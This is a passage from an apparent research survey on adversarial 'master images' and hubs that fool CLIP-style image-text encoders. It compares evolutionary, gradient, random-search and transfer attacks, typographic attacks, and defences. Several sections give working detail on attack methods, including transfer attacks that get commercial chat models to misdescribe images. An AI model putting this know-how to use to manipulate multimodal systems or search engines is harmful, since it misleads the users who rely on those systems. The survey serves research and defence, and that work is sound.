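The third explanation is that the image encoder is too sensitive to patterns that people ignore. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that strong pixel-level attacks cut CLIP's accuracy on pet photographs from 87.4% to 0.0%. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), fine-tuning on such attacks lowers the encoder's sensitivity to pixel changes by orders of magnitude, though it also makes the encoder less expressive. Without this sensitivity, an attacker might know the ideal embedding but have no image that produces it. Sensitivity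 explains how an image can reach an unusual embedding, but not why that embedding scores higher than the true matches of many captions at once.

The image encoder's sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. The shift experiment leaves the encoder, and therefore its sensitivity, unchanged, yet new searches are much less successful.

The shifted model seems harder to fool, but the collapse of the old images is weak evidence for this. They were tuned to one scoring rule, and many changes to that rule might have broken them. A shift of the same length in a random direction would show how much of the drop is related to the gap. The new images are stronger evidence because all three do better on the original model than on the shifted model they were made for, which is the opposite of what over-tuning would produce.

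The experiment can't separate the effect of the modality gap from that of hubness, because the shift that narrows the gap also partly subtracts a common centre, which is a standard remedy for hubness. A further test could move the image and caption embeddings to a shared centre far from the origin, which closes the gap but keeps the captions concentrated, and compare the result with fully subtracting each set's centre. If the gap is the main cause of master images, both changes should stop them, but if hubness is the main cause, only the second should.

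The evidence so far fits a combination of causes better than any single one. Caption embeddings are concentrated, which gives the search a target. The modality gap and the mismatch between paired images and captions keep genuine images from scoring well, while the encoder's sensitivity lets an optimised image get close to the target.

### Does closing the gap make models more robust?

Studies of ordinary accuracy give little reason to close the gap. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly better with a larger gap on some tasks and with a smaller gap on others. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, but mainly because of other differences, such as model size. When they controlled for these, smaller gaps went with better performance. But closing the gap in a trained model didn't help. Two entries of an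 embedding were enough to separate images from texts perfectly, yet zeroing the entries that contributed most to the gap sharply reduced accuracy.

Chowers and colleagues instead measured robustness, the chance that an item's nearest neighbour stays the same when noise disturbs the embeddings. They removed from the gap vector any part that overlaps with differences between the texts, then moved the text embeddings along what was left. Accuracy stayed the same, but the models became more robust to random noise and to storing the embeddings at low precision. Accuracy on reworded answers to questions about images also rose.

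None of these disturbances was an image optimised to fool the model, but their geometry helps explain why a shift can hurt fooling images and spare genuine ones. If the images move by $-\beta\Delta$, the squared distance between an image $x$ and a caption $y$ becomes

$$\|x - \beta\Delta - y\|^2 = \|x-y\|^2 - 2\beta\,\Delta\cdot x + 2\beta\,\Delta\cdot y + \beta^2\|\Delta\|^2.$$

For a given caption, only the first two terms differ between images. If all photographs have the same value of $\Delta\cdot x$, as Chowers and colleagues' theory predicts, they get closer to the caption by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. A fooling image on the texts' side of the gap has a lower value, so it gains less than the photographs and falls behind them. An attacker can avoid this penalty by searching for an image with the same $\Delta\cdot x$ as a photograph, but that image will be less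 close to the centre of the captions. This would explain why new searches on the shifted model only partly succeed.

The 2025 cross-modality alignment method, which brings image and text features into better agreement, comes closer to an adversarial test. It kept much higher accuracy than other defences under strong pixel-level attacks on nine datasets, but those attacks only try to give one image a wrong label. Schrodi and colleagues' models would allow a more direct test, because they differ only in how complete their training captions were. If the gap and the low true scores both come from incomplete captions, an evolutionary search should find weaker master images for the model trained on full captions than for the one trained on quarter captions.

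## What the images show about learned concepts

The geometry of the embeddings explains where a master image's embedding has to be, but not which features of the image put it there. The image might contain traces of dogs or paintings that the model detects and people overlook, or its pattern might have nothing to do with those subjects.

### Scores on captions outside the target set

Freiberger and colleagues scored the image they had evolved for 25 ImageNet classes on the other 975 labels. Its average score was about 0.27 on those labels and about 0.30 on the 25 it was evolved for. On average, it outscored 74.02% of the genuine photographs in an untargeted class, or about 37 of 50. The two images they made with gradients outscored 87.3% and 88.63%.

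They suggest that the scores carry over because ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so many untargeted labels are close relatives of targeted ones. To test this, they took the nouns "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", and for each one used gradients to alter a photograph until it scored highly on half of the noun's subtypes. With a few exceptions, the image scored only slightly lower on the other half, and sometimes just as high.

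This could mean that the dog image contains something common to all dogs. But nearby text embeddings would produce the same result. If $\hat g$ is the image's embedding and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are those of two captions, all scaled to length 1, the difference between the scores is

$$s(x,c_1) - s(x,c_2) = \hat g \cdot (t_1 - t_2).$$

When two labels have a cosine of 0.9, $t_1 - t_2$ has a length of only 0.45, so an image's scores on them differ much only if its embedding points along that vector. The embedding of a beagle photograph tends somewhat to do this, because the photograph shows what distinguishes beagles from poodles. A pattern with no information about breeds scores about the same on both labels, whatever else it contains.

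The same geometry can account for the evolved image's drop from 0.30 to 0.27. Suppose an image's embedding leans towards the centre of $n$ targeted captions and otherwise favours none of them. If the average cosine between captions is $\rho$, its average score on other captions of the same kind is the following fraction of its score on the targeted ones:

$$\frac{\rho}{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

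For $n = 25$, this is 0.96 using the cosine of 0.51 that Liang and colleagues measured between CLIP's captions, and 0.88 using ImageBind's 0.219. The evolved image kept 0.90 of its score, so the overlap that almost all labels share is enough to explain the transfer, even if the image contains no visual concept.

For the experiment on subtypes, Freiberger and colleagues do not report how the dog image scores on vegetables. If it scored as well on vegetables as on the untargeted dogs, the relation between the labels would be irrelevant. A better test would check, without using captions, whether the image's embedding is closer to photographs of dogs than to photographs of vegetables. For that test, the starting photograph should show neither dogs nor vegetables.

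CLIP trains its two encoders together, so the text embeddings of "beagle" and "poodle" are probably close because their captions came with similar pictures, not just because of wording. The transfer does reflect something the model learned about dogs, but that knowledge may lie entirely in how it arranges caption embeddings.

### Blurred and greyscale copies

In the blurring experiment by Freiberger and colleagues, no region of the master images belonged to a single caption. This rules out a collage that matches ten painting captions by containing a piece of each painting, such as a smile in one corner and a starry sky in another.

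The drops in score of 0.1 to 0.2 are surprisingly large. The blurred square covers only 5% of the image, so if every part contributed equally and independently, blurring it would lower the evolved image's score by about 0.02. Perhaps the parts raise the score only in combination. Or perhaps the smooth square itself lowers the score by adding a conspicuous object to a uniform texture. Filling the square with texture from elsewhere in the image would help distinguish these explanations. The scores for "Random noise image", which the search had not targeted, changed much less, so blurring does not simply lower every score.

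Freiberger and colleagues think that CLIP learned from its varied training photographs to cope with blurred and partly hidden objects, but that this robustness does not extend to noise and adversarial patterns.

The fooling images' scores also depend on colour. When Chen and colleagues converted images to greyscale, those optimised with their FoCLIP method lost 63.2% of their score on average, while the originals lost 8.5%. These figures appear to come from ImageNet photographs, each optimised for its own class label. If so, the optimisation causes the fragility, not a mismatch between picture and caption. Greyscale conversion also clearly lowered the scores of the master images they reproduced, including the evolved one.

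Chen and colleagues speculate that CLIP relies too much on colour and neglects shape and texture. Ordinary photographs lose little of their score in greyscale, which counts against this as a general account of the model. The larger loss for gradient-optimised images could also come from how they were made. Gradient optimisation adjusts the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately, and greyscale conversion merges them. If the changes in the three channels are unrelated, and the score rises in proportion to them, only about a third of the gain survives the conversion. The score would then fall a lot even if colour had no special role in the model's concepts. This argument applies less well to the evolved image, because the decoder sets its colours together.

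### Recognisable pictures from the same score

Other searches have used the CLIP score to produce pictures that people can recognise. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random noise and used gradients to maximise

$$s(A(x), c) - \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x) - \beta \|x\|_1.$$

Here $A$ is a random alteration that rotates, shifts and rescales the image, changes its colours and sometimes adds noise. The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it makes the image smoother. The last term penalises large pixel values. The search began at 64 × 64 pixels and increased the resolution to 224 × 224 over 3,400 steps.

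The image for "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" shows what the caption describes. The image for a person jumping in a park shows the jumper blurred as if by motion. The smoothness penalties don't specify a panda or a jump, so this information must come from CLIP.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, show more directly how much depends on the way the search represents an image. They write the image as a sum of components at different resolutions, from a single colour to a full grid of pixels:

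$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each $P_r$ is an $r \times r$ image, enlarged to 224 × 224 before the sum. The search changes all the components at once. A coarse component adds up the gradient over a large area, so changes in the same direction across that area grow quickly, while changes that cancel between neighbouring pixels have little effect on it.

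Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Optimising the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Averaging over three CLIP models and over shifted, noisy copies of the image gave some structure. A coherent picture appeared only when they added the components at different resolutions. They conclude that many images, some natural and others noise-like, have roughly the same embedding, and that the search method determines which kind it finds.

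The evidence consists mainly of example pictures. Fort and Whitaker did not test whether people could name what the pictures show. They report that quality varied between runs and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Still, pictures of volcanic eruptions and of Cambridge on a winter night are hard to explain if the model has learned only arbitrary pixel patterns. They also make the static-like look of master images weaker evidence about the model's concepts, because a search with few restrictions can produce static even when the model has learned what the object looks like.

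The inversions also show that CLIP's score can be insensitive to how the words in a caption relate to each other. For "a big dog chasing a small kitten", Kazemi and colleagues got a big kitten chasing a small dog. They relate this to an earlier finding that CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered set of words. In a picture containing a lemon and an eggplant, the model scored "purple" higher than "yellow" as the lemon's colour.

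Three inversions of the caption "a beautiful landscape" all triggered a filter for sexual content. The words closest to the caption were harmless ones such as "scenic", but those closest to the embedding of the finished image included obscene insults. An image can therefore fit its caption well by CLIP's measure and still be close to unrelated text, as a master image is.

Kazemi and colleagues warn that what they found by using CLIP to generate images may not appear in its normal use. For example, a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 inversions of "a successful student in university" as showing men. This shows what kind of image the search tends to produce, but not how the inverted model would rank photographs of male and female students.

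### Written words that override objects

Fort and Whitaker had to subtract part of the image's score on the text "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage their search from writing the caption into the picture. The same sensitivity to written words also causes errors on ordinary photographs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a team led by Goh stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes another of their examples, in which dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a unit that responds to finance, and the model classified the dog as a piggy bank.

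Researchers call these typographic attacks. The *SCAM* benchmark (2025) measures them with photographs nine people took of objects next to handwritten words, and with photographs of the same scenes without the words. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, the benchmark covered 99 vision-language models, whose accuracy fell by 26% on average.

The error has a fairly specific source in the Vision Transformer's attention heads, each of which gathers information from selected patches of the image. Some heads in the later layers pass information from patches with writing to the class token, the vector from which the model computes the image's embedding. The defence in *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses these heads without retraining the model.

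Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, separated each attention head's output into features and looked at which images activated them. Object features responded to images that resembled one another, such as pictures of Siamese cats, while writing features responded to images that had little in common except similar text. Some heads consisted overwhelmingly of one type of feature. When Liu and colleagues shifted the attention of the heads dominated by writing features away from the image patches, classification under attack improved by up to 46.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1%. A related method, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), also helped larger vision-language models answer questions about images with misleading text.

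CLIP can recognise the cat in a picture even when it labels the picture "goose" because of the writing on it. The error comes from how the model combines information about objects with information about written words. Both were useful in training, and the words helped because a web picture containing the word "iPod" often has something to do with iPods. Repeating the occlusion and scoring tests with the attention heads that respond to written words suppressed would show whether master images fool the model through the same heads.

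### Whether people can guess the labels

If fooling images contain features that people could also use, people should be able to guess which labels a model gives those images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label. In one version, participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from the other images, and 98% of them picked the machine's label more often than chance.

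Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this figure hides how often people disagreed with the machine. With 48 labels to choose from, matching it on just two of 48 images counted as above chance, and by this measure even about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the machine. They recalculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed:

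| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned image, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned image, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned image, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Label and example photographs, eight static-like images | 29.0% | 12.5% |

People clearly do better than chance, but with 48 labels they disagree with the machine on nine images out of ten.

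Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were using general features such as colour and curvature to rule out labels. For one image with a glowing orange curve, participants chose between the network's label, "volcano", and "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit such a curve. Across ten images with four labels each, participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time when the other labels were similar in this way and 49.8% when they were random, compared with 25% by chance. The network gave its own label more than 99% confidence against all the other ImageNet labels, so it was using something that the participants were not.

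The researchers deliberately made the task hard, choosing the similar labels by their own judgement. But when they generated new static-like images against AlexNet and ResNet-18, people matched these to the machine's labels only at chance level. In another experiment, with images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement was above chance with random labels but slightly below chance with similar ones. So people do not necessarily use the features that many networks share.

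Zhou and Firestone argue that an image can look like something without appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. The church windows that CLIP-GLaSS produced from a caption describing a face with glasses fit this description well. A classifier has to choose a label, so its output cannot show the difference. This is a weaker explanation for CLIP's mistake, because CLIP can give every caption a low score.

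All these experiments used ordinary classifiers, and their results may not hold for CLIP. In a comparable test, people could look at two master images made for different sets of captions and try to match each image to its set.

### Three interpretations

#### Real features that people do not use

On this view, the model is right about the statistics of its training data, and people use different clues. Fort and Whitaker take this position, calling both the natural and the noise-like images genuinely predictive of an embedding. Dujmović and colleagues also accept that networks use "non-robust features", which predict a category but change with small alterations to the image. CLIP's response to written words makes this view plausible, because it shows that CLIP will use clues that predict a caption even if they have nothing to do with the object's shape.

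If such features belong to photographs in general, other models trained on similar photographs should respond to them too. The evidence is mixed. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to about a fifth of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against GoogLeNet, but a second OpenCLIP encoder almost never matched Gupta and colleagues' dotted canvases to their targets. A more direct test would be to train a new model on single-caption fooling images, labelled with the captions they match, and see whether it recognises real photographs.

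This interpretation fits master images less well. An image that scores 0.33 on nearly all of ten captions gives almost no information about which caption is right. It may contain real features, but they cannot be the ones that distinguish "The Scream" from "Guernica".

#### Cues that separate captions

CLIP's training loss only compares scores, so it never directly requires the parts of an object to be present or in the right place. Dujmović and colleagues cite an extreme case in which networks trained on images where a single pixel indicated the category learned to use that pixel and ignored everything else. The exchanged sizes of the dog and the kitten are consistent with this explanation, as are the red stitches that were enough for an image to be classified as a baseball in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

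But the inversions count against the strong claim that CLIP learned *only* such cues. Inverting a model that had learned only separate cues should produce jumbles of those cues, whereas the inverted images contain whole animals, recognisable faces and buildings in perspective. Distinguishing a caption from 32,767 others can also require detailed information about how things look. Kazemi and colleagues got better images from a model trained on 400 million pairs than from models trained on 12 or 15 million, although the datasets differed in more than size. Both results fit the weaker claim that CLIP learned a good deal about the structure of objects, but that an image can get a high score without having that structure.

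#### Inputs too unnatural to be informative

Training did not prepare the model for patterns unlike anything in its data, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles photographs. The different effects of blurring and greyscale conversion support this view, as does the CLIP score's good agreement with human judgement on ordinary captioned photographs.

The typographic attacks limit this argument, because a photograph of an apple with a note on it is an ordinary input, as are the lemon and the eggplant. Even without master images, these errors show that the model mishandles some everyday pictures.

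Whether master images show that CLIP's concept of a dog is incomplete also depends on what it means to have a concept, which is disputed. They are direct evidence of this if having the concept includes recognising that static is not a dog, but static is irrelevant if it only means telling dogs from cats in photographs. Nothing in CLIP's training teaches it to recognise that static is not a dog. Even the mismatched pairs in SigLIP's training combined ordinary images with other images' captions.

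## Comparison with pixel-level attacks

An attacker who has a CLIP-style model's weights can compute the gradient with a backward pass through the image encoder and use it to change the pixels directly, without a generator or an evolution strategy. Freiberger and colleagues ran two such pixel-level attacks on the same models and captions as their evolutionary search.

### Free pixels and limited changes

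Both attacks try to raise the lowest score across the captions, as the evolutionary search does. Gradient descent on free pixels starts from a random image and repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x s(x, c_{\min}), \qquad c_{\min} = \arg\min_{c_k} s(x, c_k)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $c_{\min}$ is the caption with the lowest score at that moment. Only this caption influences the step. When its score overtakes another caption's, the other caption determines the next step, so the scores rise in turn and stay nearly level. Freiberger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each pixel value. Nothing ties the pixels to one another or to a real picture, and the finished image looks like noise.

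Projected gradient descent starts from a real image $x_0$ and keeps the result close to it:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x, c_{\min}))\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so every pixel value with a nonzero derivative moves up or down by $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 15$, the settings for the painting image, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 85 to 115. It can reach either end in 15 steps, and the rest of the 1,000 steps correct the direction in which each value has moved.

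Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. For a small change $\delta$, the score on a caption $c$ changes by about

$$\sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial s(x,c)}{\partial x_i} \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s(x,c)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

and it reaches the upper bound when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative. An image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so raising a score by 0.3 takes less than a millionth from each on average. A gradient gives all the directions at once. A search that sees only scores would struggle to find them one at a time, because changing a single value by 15 has almost no measurable effect.

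### Results on the same captions

On the ten painting captions, the free-pixel image scores 0.54 or 0.55 and the altered photograph 0.45 to 0.49, while the evolved image scores about 0.33 on most of them. On the 25 ImageNet classes, one of the 1,250 genuine images outscores the free-pixel image, three outscore the altered photograph, and 26 outscore the evolved image.

The ImageNet percentages make the attacks look more alike than they are. The best genuine painting scores 0.33 on its own caption. On every caption, the free-pixel image scores at least 0.21 above that and the altered photograph at least 0.12 above it, but the evolved image is barely higher. If a larger collection contained better matches for the captions, they would outscore the evolved image first.

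The gradient attacks also needed far less compute. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, 1,000 gradient steps take as long as scoring 3,000 images. The evolutionary search scored 558,000 images for the paintings, nearly 190 times as many, and had to decode each one.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the evolved image's lower scores to the smaller search space and the lack of gradients, but their experiment can't separate the two causes. An attacker with the weights could optimise the 7,056 latent numbers using gradients through the decoder. If that raised the scores to 0.54, the missing gradients would explain the difference. If the scores stalled near 0.33, the smaller search space would be the more likely cause.

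### More captions and other encoders

Freiberger and colleagues extended the limited attack to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Scores fell as the number of classes grew, but even the images for all 1,000 labels scored as well as or better than most genuine images on their own labels. Longer runs might reduce the decline, because these had only 1,000 steps and each of the 1,000 captions could therefore determine one step on average.

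They also attacked three other models with projected gradient descent, using 25 to 100 classes. The master images clearly outscored genuine images on BLIP and SigLIP, but only matched them on CLIP-RN50x64, a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder. SigLIP's training doesn't make captions compete, as the softmax in CLIP's loss does, so master images don't depend on that softmax. Each attack used the gradients of its target model, so these tests show that each model has its own master images, but not that one image can fool several models.

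### A different objective: FoCLIP

FoCLIP, the method by Chen and colleagues, also needs the model's weights. It starts from a picture of sunflowers and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x,c_i) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[s(x,c_i)\big] + \beta\,L_{\text{pixel}}(x).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the two penalties. The first term rewards a high average score, so every caption influences every step, unlike in an attack on the minimum. The variance term keeps the scores level. The last term penalises pixel values outside a chosen range from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

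$$L_{\text{pixel}}(x) = \mathrm{mean}\big[\max(0, x-b_u) + \max(0, b_l-x)\big]$$

With a range of 0 to 1, this penalty discourages pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store, but it doesn't limit how far the image may move from the sunflowers. Because the penalty doesn't forbid those values, saving the finished image could clip some pixels and change its score.

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with a large step size, then up to 50,000 with a smaller one. With a range of 0 to 1, the average score on the painting captions was nearly 0.66, and the highest they report is 0.709, for the "Mona Lisa". They also report better scores than the free-pixel attack after 1,000 steps. But FoCLIP used a different starting image, optimiser and step size, so the objective may not be the main reason for the improvement.

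The results for other ranges suggest that individual runs varied a lot. A range of −0.17 to 0.90 gave a clear image with an average score of about 0.64, while the similar range of −0.15 to 0.80 gave a very unclear one with an average of about 0.2. The clearest image, from a range of −0.06 to 0.55, scored only 0.32. Chen and colleagues judged clarity by looking at the images.

### Adversarial hubs

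Zhang and colleagues designed their attack for search engines. They distinguish "reckless" hubs, which only degrade the results, from "rational" hubs, which still show what the attacker wants people to see, such as an advertisement. They tested rational hubs, starting from an ordinary photograph and using projected gradient descent with $\varepsilon = 16$ to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 captions.

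The test collection had 5,000 photographs from MS COCO and 25,000 captions, five per photograph. For each encoder, the researchers made 100 hubs, each from a random photograph and 100 random captions, and added them to the collection one at a time. With ImageBind, a hub ranked first for 85.1% of the captions on average, although only 0.4% of them had been used to make it. The correct photograph ranked first for 10.9% of captions, down from 48.4%. It still appeared in the top ten for 79.8%, compared with 81.0% before, because one hub takes up only one position.

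Other experiments with ImageBind show what the attack depends on:

- **The size of the change.** Hubs ranked first for 62.8% of captions with $\varepsilon = 8$ and 90.5% with $\varepsilon = 32$. Doubling the limit again, to 64, raised this only to 91.5%.
- **The target embedding.** Moving the image towards the most central individual caption, instead of the average, cut the result from 85.1% to 11.8%.
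- **Knowledge of the queries.** An attacker who used captions from a video dataset instead of MS COCO got 35.8%. Captions for sounds gave 10.6%, and descriptions from a dataset of bird photographs gave 4.8%.

An attacker can also target one subject. Zhang and colleagues made hubs from captions containing a chosen word, and these ranked first for 28.6% of the captions with that word but only 0.2% of all captions. When they grouped captions by embedding similarity, a hub for one group ranked first for every caption in it, but also for 8.6% of captions overall.

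The result for $\varepsilon = 8$ contrasts with the limited attack by Freiberger and colleagues, which worked poorly at $\varepsilon$ of 10 or less. The hubs suggest that no fixed threshold applies to all models and objectives. A master image may need larger changes because it must win on every target, while a hub can lose on many captions and still succeed on average.

The ResNet results also differ between the two attacks, and neither an encoder's design nor its accuracy predicts how easy it is to attack. CLIP-RN50x64 seemed somewhat resistant to master images, but OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 was the easiest of the four encoders to fool with hubs, which succeeded on 97.6% of captions. Even without a hub, OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 ranks the right photograph first for only 28.3% of captions, so a hub has weaker matches to outrank. AudioCLIP, an encoder for text, images and sound, is less accurate still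 at 18.8%, yet hubs succeeded on only 62.0% of its captions.

### Pixel-level attacks without the target's weights

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to make hubs without the target's gradients. The first adapts Square Attack, a random search that changes square blocks of pixels and keeps a change if it improves the objective. Here the objective was closeness to the average caption, and the search could use up to 100,000 queries to the target. The second, a transfer attack, follows gradients on three other encoders, adding their losses with equal weight, and then uses the finished image on the target without any queries.

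The table shows how often the hub ranked first on the 25,000 captions.

| Target encoder | Gradients of the target | Random search | Transfer from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 0.7% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP, Vision Transformer | 84.4% | 0.7% | 76.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The random search did have an effect. Its hubs had median ranks between 42 and 121, compared with about 2,500 for an arbitrary image in this collection. They appeared in the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions, but this share varied greatly between runs.

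The limit on pixel changes probably explains much of the difficulty. Gupta and colleagues' dotted canvases reached 0.33 on a single caption with half as many queries, but their search could set any pixel to any value. Under a limit of 16, each change has a much smaller effect. The hub also had to match the average of 100 captions, but that average is a single vector and not necessarily harder to approach than one caption.

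Similarities between the models explain the seemingly contradictory transfer results. ImageBind was built on OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer and keeps its core image encoder. When either model was the target, the other was one of the three surrogates, so the attacker effectively had a close copy of the target's image encoder. Without such a copy, the hub ranked first for 0.1% or 0.2% of captions, compared with the 0.02% expected of a random image.

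Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a minor obstacle, because most systems use one of a few encoders and an attacker can often guess which. They tested this on an image search application from the vector database company Pinecone. The application uses a proprietary version of CLIP and takes images instead of text as queries. The proprietary weights gave only partial protection, since hubs made with OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer still ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

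### Why the figures cannot rank the searches

The 97.92% for the evolved image and the 0.7% to 5.0% for random pixel search measure different things, so comparing them does not show that a generator makes black-box attacks far more effective.

The 97.92% doesn't determine how often the evolved image would rank first. The 26 genuine images that outscored it could all belong to one class, which would leave it first in the other 24, or they could be spread over all 25 classes, which would leave it first in none. Freiberger and colleagues report that it ranked first in most classes. In a shared collection, images from other classes could also outrank it.

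The hub percentages count only the captions for which the hub ranked first among 5,000 photographs. With ImageBind, the random-search hub had a median rank of about 120, so for a typical caption it outscored nearly 98% of the collection. This is a weaker result than the evolved image's similar figure, because nearly all of those photographs had nothing to do with the caption. The right photograph usually ranked first or second, far above the hub.

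The conditions also differ. The random search could change each pixel value by at most 16 and had 100,000 queries. The evolutionary search had no limit on pixel changes and scored about 6 to 14 times as many images. The hubs were tested on thousands of captions that the attacker had not used, while the 97.92% figure covers only targeted labels. There were 100 hubs for each encoder, but only one evolved image for each set of captions.

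A fair test would give the latent and pixel-level searches the same encoder, captions, fitness function, number of scored images and image collection, and would repeat each search several times. It would measure how often the resulting image ranks first in the collection and what share of the collection it outscores, on both targeted and untargeted captions. A perturbation limit should apply to both searches or to neither. A latent search can meet such a limit if it clips every decoded image to within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen photograph before scoring it.

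The test should also include CMA-ES on a small pixel image enlarged to full size. A colour image of 48 × 49 pixels has 7,056 values, as many as the latent grid for the paintings. If this search worked as well as the latent search, the decoder would help mainly by reducing the number of variables, not through anything it learned about images.

Until someone runs such a test, the results are best read as a description of each attack under its own conditions:

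| Attack | Access needed | Images evaluated | Appearance | Result | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freiberger and colleagues, free pixels | Weights | 1,000 | Noise | 0.54–0.55 on ten captions | Not tested |
| Freiberger and colleagues, limited changes | Weights | 1,000 | Photograph with visible artefacts | 0.45–0.49 on ten captions | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, FoCLIP | Weights | 1,000 to about 51,000 | Varies with the pixel range, clear at best | Average of nearly 0.66 on ten captions | Not tested |
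| Zhang and colleagues, hubs | Weights | 1,000 | Slightly altered photograph | First for 62% to 98% of captions | About 76% with a shared image encoder, otherwise at most 0.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, random search | Embeddings or scores | Up to 100,000 | Slightly altered photograph | First for 0.7% to 5.0% of captions | Not tested |
| Freiberger and colleagues, evolved image | Scores | 558,000 | Grainy texture | 0.32–0.38 on ten captions | Not tested |

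### Recent attacks on closed models

Transfer has worked much better against commercial chat models that accept images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In this attack, called M-Attack, the attacker picks an image that matches the description they want the model to give. They then change another image until the two have similar embeddings in a surrogate model whose weights they have.

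M-Attack compares crops of the two images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that the gradients from different crops are nearly perpendicular, so successive steps pull the image in unrelated directions. Its revised attack combines the gradients from several crops at each step. It also uses surrogates that divide images into patches of different sizes, because attacks transfer poorly between encoders with different patch sizes. The paper reports better results than M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

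These attacks show that an image can fool a model whose weights the attacker has never seen, which the hubs mostly failed to do without a related surrogate. But the attacks only need to get one wrong description from a chat model, whereas a hub has to outrank thousands of photographs on thousands of captions. Their success makes transferable master images more plausible, but doesn't show that they exist.

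Other researchers look for universal perturbations, where one fixed change fools a model on many images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) applies this approach to closed chat models. A master image differs in that it reuses one image across many captions. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer remains limited in some cases, particularly when the attack is allowed to change the input only slightly.

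*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds evolutionary search to a gradient-based attack that tries to make models mistake one object for another in four tasks, including captioning and object detection. The attack updates nine versions of the pixel change with a gradient step each, then keeps the best third and produces new versions from them through mutation and averaging. It also evolves a second population, made up of text embeddings close to the object's real category, and pushes the image away from them.

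On Florence-2, a model that handles all four tasks, the average success rate with $\varepsilon = 32$ was 69.8%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary projected gradient descent. Restricting the change to the object raised the baseline to 56.3%, and evolving the pixel changes as well raised it to 65.3%. Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of a population with a formula. If one random starting point succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent starting points succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.1$ and $K = 9$, that is 61%. But the formula also applies to nine separate gradient attacks, so a fair control would run all nine and keep the best result. The comparison lacks this control, so the extra attempts may account for part of the gain.

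### When latent search is worth its cost

OpenAI's CLIP and many OpenCLIP models are free to download, so latent search makes little sense against them if the attacker only wants high scores. Freiberger and colleagues also ran their black-box search on public models. Their experiment shows what an attacker could do with scores alone, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to work that way.

Even when the weights are secret, a transfer attack is easier to try first. The attacker can make several images using public encoders and check with a few queries whether any of them works. If none does, for instance because the service trained its own encoder from scratch, latent search becomes useful, as long as the service returns precise scores and allows enough queries. Even then, a pixel search without a perturbation limit might work as well with less effort.

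The choice of attack also depends on the attacker's purpose. A grainy texture can disrupt search results, but advertising a product requires an image that people still recognise. The altered photographs are far more suitable for this than textures evolved from a random latent vector.

Latent search is easier to justify in research, where the generator may be part of what is being studied. Someone who wants to know whether a face generator can produce ordinary-looking faces that fool a model has to search that generator's images. Evolution is also useful when part of the system has no usable gradient, as with the fingerprint matcher. If the generator and the model are both differentiable and their weights are available, gradient search through the generator is the natural first choice, and evolution can be used to check whether it missed better images.

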